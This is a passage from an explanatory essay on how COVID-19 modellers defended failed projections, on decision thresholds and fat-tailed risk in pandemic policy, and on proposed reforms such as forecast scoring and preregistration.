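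These were real admissions, but Medley did not present a systematic evaluation. He also defended the modelling committee's decision not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, saying that any estimate would be a guess and that politicians would focus on the favoured scenario and forget the uncertainty. When the chairman of the MPs' committee suggested that modellers must be better than lay people at judging which scenarios were likely, Medley replied, "Quite possibly, but we have not tested that." If the modellers had recorded their judgements before each wave, they could have compared them with the outcomes.

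Medley told the MPs that the worst thing for him would be the government asking why nobody had warned it how bad things could get. The chairman replied that this could create an unconscious bias towards pessimism. Modellers who fear blame for a low projection more than for a high one have a reason to lean towards high ones, even if they have no policy in mind. Medley denied any such bias and said the impression came partly from journalists concentrating on the worst cases.

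People don't always agree on why a prediction failed. In Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Update Debate* (2022), Johnson says the Omicron results were too high because the models assumed too high a severity. Medley told MPs two months later that the modelling had included severities as low as a tenth of the Delta variant's, and that severity was not necessarily the main influence on the size of the wave. Modellers could test both explanations by rerunning the models and correcting the severity, the time between infections and people's behaviour one at a time.

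Johnson also told Parliament that the models were "not forecasts, but mathematical projections", reinterpreting the failed prediction instead of admitting that it failed. Hellewell had noted earlier that the chair of the modelling committee used the same defence.

Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, physicists at the University of Illinois, built an individual-based model to guide the university's reopening in the autumn of 2020. It indicated that testing every student twice a week, together with masks, contact tracing and other measures, would prevent exponential spread. Quanta Magazine reports that nearly 800 students had tested positive by 3 September, one week into the term. The model had projected fewer than that by late November. The university suspended all nonessential activities. Goldenfeld and Maslov both explained and reinterpreted the failed prediction.

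Goldenfeld explained that the team had not expected students to go to parties after testing positive and being told to quarantine. This explanation is specific, and contact-tracing records could help to confirm it. But he also said the model was meant to find out whether the measures could work, not to predict the number of cases. The model failed by that standard too, because the measures did not work as it had indicated.

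### Experts' defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar replies among political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compares their forecasts with what happened and lists the ways they defended the failed ones. CXO Advisory summarises three of these "belief system defenses" as off on timing, close call and bad luck. The table matches the book's seven defences with replies from epidemic modelling.

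| Defence | What the expert argues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The prediction depended on something that did not happen | Johnson: the models were projections, not forecasts |
| Outside shock | An unexpected event intervened | Goldenfeld: students broke quarantine |
| Close call | The predicted outcome nearly happened | Medley: things turned out well, but need not have |
| Off on timing | The predicted outcome is still coming | The Spanish government's later dates for the peak |
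| Unpredictable world | Nobody could have known | Medley: human behaviour is largely unpredictable |
| Right mistake | It was better to err in this direction | Ferguson: "wrong in the right direction" |
| Bad luck | An unlikely outcome happened to occur | None of these cases |

The last row is empty because the British scenarios came without probabilities. Modellers can convincingly blame bad luck only if they said beforehand how likely the outcome was.

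Any of these defences can be true, and Medley's remark about behaviour surely is to some extent. A better sign of whether people have accepted a failure is how much confidence they lose in their model. Suppose a modeller is 80 per cent sure of a model that gave cases a 90 per cent chance of rising. The alternative model gave them a 30 per cent chance, and cases fall. By Bayes' rule, the modeller's confidence should drop to

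(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36.

Tetlock made this kind of calculation for experts whose forecasts had failed. He called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who rely on one big idea hedgehogs. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, reports that foxes changed their confidence by about 59 per cent of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. In the example, a fox would end up 54 per cent sure of the model and a hedgehog 72 per cent sure. Hedgehogs sometimes became more confident after a failure. These percentages come from political experts and may not apply to epidemiologists. Nobody can make the calculation for modellers who never say how likely their scenarios are.

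Collins adds that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. This mistake may be unintentional, and public, dated forecasts prevent it.

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock follows experts after their forecasts appear to succeed or fail. Modellers can also scrutinise their successes. If unexpected behaviour can spoil a good model's projection, it can also make a bad model's projection come true. The Scenario Modeling Hub did scrutinise its successes, whereas Ackland praised CovidSim's accuracy because of a fit that needed a new value of R0.

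Critics of the mainstream models made failed predictions too. In March 2020 John Ioannidis wrote in the health publication STAT that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those people died. The United States eventually recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis could fairly say that his conditions were not met, because far more than 1 per cent of Americans caught the virus. But he and his colleagues did not allow the same defence when they compared the projection for mad cow disease in sheep with actual deaths.

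Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Stanford University, made a forecast that was unusually easy to check. On 25 July 2020 he predicted that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. His test for whether it was over was that weekly deaths from all causes would be back to normal. The forecast was badly wrong. Reported deaths passed 170,000 in the middle of August, and deaths from all causes were still well above normal at the end of the month.

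## What untested models can and cannot do for policy

Officials often have to act before anyone has tested the models available to them. In March 2020 no COVID-19 model had a track record of predictions, and in December 2021 none had one for Omicron. Officials can still ask how wrong a model would have to be for a different decision to be better.

### A small decision table

Suppose a region must decide today whether to open extra hospital beds. The beds cost £2 million. Without them, a surge would do £20 million of harm, and they would prevent £16 million of that. These figures are invented, and any real ones would be disputed because they put a price on illness and death.

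| | Surge | No surge |
|---|---|---|
| Open the beds | £6 million | £2 million |
| Do nothing | £20 million | £0 |

If p is the probability of a surge, opening the beds costs 2 + 4p on average and doing nothing costs 20p. These costs are equal when p is 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. This threshold is the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting prevents in a surge.

Suppose an untested model puts the chance of a surge at 60 per cent. It would have to overstate the chance almost fivefold before opening the beds became the wrong choice. Officials who distrust the model might say only that the chance is between 20 and 90 per cent, but every value in that range favours opening the beds. A range from 5 to 20 per cent is much narrower but leaves the decision open. Nixon and colleagues contrast a 1 per cent chance of exceeding hospital capacity with a 25 per cent chance, and in this example the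 two would lead to opposite decisions.

If the region were considering business closures that cost £10 million and prevented the same harm, the threshold would be 62.5 per cent. The range from 20 to 90 per cent would no longer settle the decision, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold, and a small error in the model's 60 per cent could reverse it. An untested model can therefore justify a cheap precaution much more easily than an expensive one. The beds are worth their cost even if seven in eight alarms are false.

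A close fit to past counts does not supply the probability. The logistic and Gompertz curves fitted the same invented outbreak about equally well but put its peak 17 days apart. Officials can do even less with a range that comes without probabilities, such as the 100 to 10,000 daily hospital admissions projected for England in July 2021. Streicher and colleagues compare it to planning a party for between 100 and 10,000 guests. Officials could still have told from the range whether hospitals needed more beds if hospitals could cope with 12,000 admissions a day, or with only 50, but not if their limit was 3,000.

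The region could also wait a week. Suppose it would then know for certain whether a surge was coming, but beds opened late would prevent only half as much harm. Waiting costs nothing if there is no surge and £14 million if there is one, so opening the beds now is better only if p is above 20 per cent. That threshold would return to 12.5 per cent if late beds were useless, and waiting would always be best if they worked just as well. When infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, so better information can easily arrive too late to be worth waiting for.

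### Precaution under fat tails

The table relies on averages. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that averages are a poor guide to pandemics, because the number of deaths has a fat-tailed distribution. For large x, the chance that a pandemic kills more than x people is roughly

P(X > x) = Cx^(−α),

where C is a constant and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated that α is below one. If α were 0.5, a death toll 100 times as high would be only 10 times less likely. Each hundredfold step up in size would then add ten times as much to the expected number of deaths as the step before, and the average would have no limit. In reality the world's population sets a limit, but a few rare catastrophes would still dominate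 the average, and a long record of ordinary epidemics would reveal little about it.

As long as an epidemic grows exponentially, uncertainty about its growth rate raises the expected number of infections. Suppose infections grow at a daily rate of either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. At the average rate, 0.2, they would multiply about 400-fold in 30 days. But the average of the two possible outcomes is about a 4,000-fold increase, because the faster epidemic contributes nearly all of it.

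Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should stop such threats early, while this is still cheap, and should require "evidence of no harm" before relaxing. Ioannidis and others had calculated that in many badly hit places, people under 65 faced a daily risk of dying from COVID-19 like that of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues reject this comparison because car crashes are not contagious, so a thousand deaths on the road today do not cause more tomorrow.

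Taleb (2020) wrote in an earlier version, *On single point forecasts for fat tailed variables*, that uncertainty should make us follow "the most paranoid route". The joint paper adds "under some conditions" and limits the argument to threats that multiply and endanger whole societies. It recommends quarantine for travellers, control of superspreading events and cheap measures such as masks. It treats lockdowns as a consequence of missing these steps. They can be useful for a while at the start but can do lasting damage.

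Ioannidis and colleagues reply that a precaution can do more harm than it prevents. They liken a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house, unlike seat belts, which are cheap. They also ask how unlikely a disaster must be before a government may ignore it, for example 0.1 or 0.001 per cent. They argue that governments that consider the worst case for the disease should also consider it for the measures. Their example, itself a projection, is an estimate that prolonged lockdown might cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

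They deny that Ioannidis advised governments to wait. They say the STAT article set out two extremes, 10,000 American deaths and 50 million deaths, to show how little anyone knew. They accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths were possible, but think better data should have determined how long it lasted.

The two sides also disagree about the historical record. Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are the most famous ones, and that thousands of others with more than 1,000 deaths probably went unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answer that random samples of 30 of the 72 give similar values of α. Resampling the known epidemics cannot reveal the missing ones. Most of those were probably small, so leaving them out has little effect on the shape of the extreme tail, but it can greatly exaggerate the chance that a new outbreak will become a catastrophe,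 which is what a government facing a new virus wants to know.

Both sides accept drastic action in the first weeks of a pandemic, when uncertainty is greatest, and both favour masks, fewer mass gatherings and less travel. They differ over long lockdowns. Fat tails mean that a lockdown might prevent extreme harm, which lowers the threshold for acting, while its possible side effects raise that threshold. If the side effects could also be extreme, fat tails alone do not show whether to lock down, and somebody still has to judge how likely each extreme is.

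### Evidence, action and the duty to justify

In a May 2020 exchange in the magazine Boston Review, Jonathan Fuller, a physician and philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, saw "two competing philosophies of scientific knowledge" in the crisis (*Models v. Evidence*). Public health epidemiologists use models and many kinds of data. Clinical epidemiologists, such as Ioannidis, come from the tradition of evidence-based medicine and put most trust in large randomised trials. Hellewell (2020) notes in *When are models "just a model"?* that such trials are slow and expensive. Fuller wanted epidemiology to borrow from both traditions. In a passage that Dinerstein quotes in *Coronavirus*, he asks it to be "liberal in its reasoning but conservative in its conclusions" and to act while still collecting information.

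The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that the real disagreement was about action. He argued that scientists should use every kind of evidence, and that a government facing a fast-spreading virus has to decide with the evidence it has. It should weigh the harm of being wrong in each direction, as the decision table does. Lipsitch acknowledged that, to his knowledge, Ioannidis had never opposed the early measures, but thought his constant criticism of the evidence gave the impression that he did. In Boston Review's summary, Ioannidis responded that policymakers must take the harms of pandemic policies seriously.

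Randomised trials were unlikely to settle the largest questions. Ioannidis and colleagues cite pre-pandemic trials in which hand washing cut the odds of influenza infection by 38 per cent. But no comparable trials of national lockdowns existed in March 2020, and waiting for one would have meant choosing not to lock down in the meantime. The dispute over acting without trial evidence has outlasted the emergency, and Undark's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) describes it recurring over masks and school closures.

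Some philosophers think that coercion needs better evidence than other policies do. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) accept that lockdowns can be justified in theory, but argue that governments failed to justify the ones they imposed because their data and models were too poor. Their complaint is about leaders' reasons, which could be bad even if the lockdowns turned out well, and they do not claim that milder policies would have been better.

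Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, dispute the facts behind this argument, but they also say that nobody has yet convincingly answered the question in their title. Part of the disagreement is about what a government has to justify. Poor evidence counts against a lockdown if the government has to justify only restricting liberty. If it must also justify leaving people exposed to infection, poor evidence counts against both choices and cannot decide between them.

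A government could meet much of this duty without an accurate model. It could publish its estimates of the harm a measure would cause and prevent, the probability of disaster above which the measure would be justified, and the lowest probability of disaster it considers credible. If even the lowest credible probability is above that threshold, the case for acting does not depend on the model's best estimate. The government would have to repeat the exercise each time it extended the measure, because the harm accumulates and the data improve.

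### Two proposals for better modelling

Northcott, who thought CovidSim's projections deserved no weight, traces the problem to unstable causes. Gravity works the same way everywhere, so astronomers can use one model for every newly discovered moon. No single model can cover the path of a toy moon that a child is carrying around a toy planet, because the path depends on whether the child is tired, bored or sharing the toy with a friend. Northcott thinks epidemics are like the toy moon. The effect of border controls, for example, depends on a country's trade, its transport links, its quarantine hotels and the virus itself. Governments add to the instability when they keep changing the rules. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) say in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that these changes make forecasts less accurate.

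CovidSim is a general model with more than 900 parameters that has been applied to many epidemics. Northcott recommends instead choosing a model for each case and trusting it only if local evidence supports it. His example is a December 2020 study by Erik Volz and colleagues, also at Imperial College London, which estimated how much faster the Alpha variant spread in England. One of its models needed only two numbers from outside the study, the time between infections and the reproduction number of the older virus. Five lines of analysis gave consistent results, showing that Alpha raised the reproduction number by roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

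Volz's team also tested another explanation, that Alpha merely had a shorter incubation period. If so, Alpha cases should have fallen faster than the older virus's wherever the epidemic was shrinking, but they did not. The evidence had limits, because two of the five analyses used the same test results and Alpha's advantage seems to have changed after the study ended. But the team had warned against applying its estimate to other conditions.

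The comparison with CovidSim is somewhat unfair, because Volz's team measured something that was already happening, whereas Ferguson's had to compare policies that Britain had not tried. Northcott replies that the important difference is whether evidence supports the model. He suggests that advisers in March 2020 could have reasoned informally from the outbreaks in China and Italy, earlier epidemics and knowledge of British hospitals. This would probably have justified only very rough projections, but those might have been enough for a decision with a low threshold.

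Streicher and colleagues criticise two sets of British projections, from July and December 2021, and blame reliance on one type of model. The government's advisers reported on four models in July and two in December, all of them mechanistic. Streicher and colleagues want descriptive models used alongside mechanistic ones. If the two types disagree, at least one is wrong and modellers know to look for the error. If they agree, the result deserves more confidence, although how much more depends on whether they could share a mistake. Two methods that each fail 20 per cent of the time will both fail only 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. But if both assume that people will keep behaving as they do now, then almost every time one fails, the other may fail too.

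For Omicron, the two proposals lead to the same advice. Streicher's group started from the wave in one South African province and adjusted for unrecorded deaths, which is the kind of local reasoning Northcott recommends. They also point out that only 9 per cent of hospital patients died in South Africa's Omicron wave. The worst British projection implied 60 per cent, which should have prompted questions before anyone published it.

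Earlier in the pandemic, neither proposal would have done as well. Streicher and colleagues concede that in July 2021 no other country offered a similar guide to reopening. One descriptive model available in March 2020, IHME's curve based on Wuhan, was badly wrong. Comparing it with CovidSim would have shown that the two disagreed, but not which to believe. Northcott warns that even agreement between methods means little unless there is reason to trust each one separately.

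But officials who follow Northcott's advice also need to know when a model that suited last month's epidemic has stopped working. They can get an early sign by running a descriptive forecast beside it, because the two will start to diverge. Some relationships are also more stable than one would expect from the toy moon example. Deaths follow infections by several weeks in many countries, and the risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age. A modeller can apply these relationships elsewhere with much more confidence than an estimate of what closing schools will do.

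### What reforms would have caught

Several proposed reforms would have exposed particular errors, though not always in time. Registering predictions in advance is the best tested. Ioannidis and colleagues thought models were "very difficult, if not impossible, to pre-register", since modellers have to keep adjusting them. The forecast hubs avoided this problem by registering the forecasts and letting the models change. Public scoring revealed the faults of IHME's first intervals within days, and Lopez and colleagues later found from such scores how overconfident case forecasts became during surges. Scoring could not have helped with Report 9, which had no earlier COVID-19 forecasts to score, or with scenarios that came without probabilities.

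Comparing American case models with a simple baseline would have identified the roughly two-thirds that did worse than "no change". Chharia and colleagues worry that the CDC gave such models an official stamp of approval by hosting them. An agency could decline to publish models that keep losing to the baseline. But it should also score how well they predict surges, because a "no change" forecast never predicts one, and the region in the decision table would accept several false alarms to get a warning. A model that beats the baseline may still be wrong about the effect of a policy.

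Nixon and colleagues recommend the EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, a checklist of what epidemic forecasting papers should report. In their review of American papers, 36 per cent stated no limitations, an omission that an editor using a checklist would notice. But that editor would probably have passed IHME's early work, which reported uncertainty intervals, even though those intervals were wrong.

Clearer reporting could also have prevented confusion about the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's estimate of how many deaths could have been avoided if measures had started a week earlier. It was unclear which measures this meant. The statistics regulator's check in 2026 cleared this up, but it would have been more useful before the Inquiry published its summary.

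Published post-mortems can stop modellers from repeating a mistake. A review of the July 2021 projections would have drawn attention to how people react to rising infections, five months before the Omicron projections again relied on past behaviour. Such a review could not have revealed that Omicron was milder. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that scientists who correct or retract a poor model should get credit instead of blame, and their own paper discusses failed forecasts by one of its three authors.

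People also have to act on what a post-mortem finds. Deirdre Hine's official review of Britain's response to swine flu, published in 2010, found that ministers and officials had expected too much from modelling early on, when data were scarce. In 2020, the British government again asked modellers for numbers that the data could not yet support.

The broadest proposal is a manifesto that Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2020. They ask modellers to pay attention to their assumptions, the temptation to overcomplicate models, how they frame a question, the consequences of giving a number, and what they do not know. This advice is too general to score a model against. But the point about framing identifies a gap that the other reforms would miss, because a model can forecast deaths perfectly and still leave out most of what a decision depends on. Report 9 estimated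 deaths and demand for intensive care under each policy, but not the policies' costs, so no official could have worked out a threshold from it.
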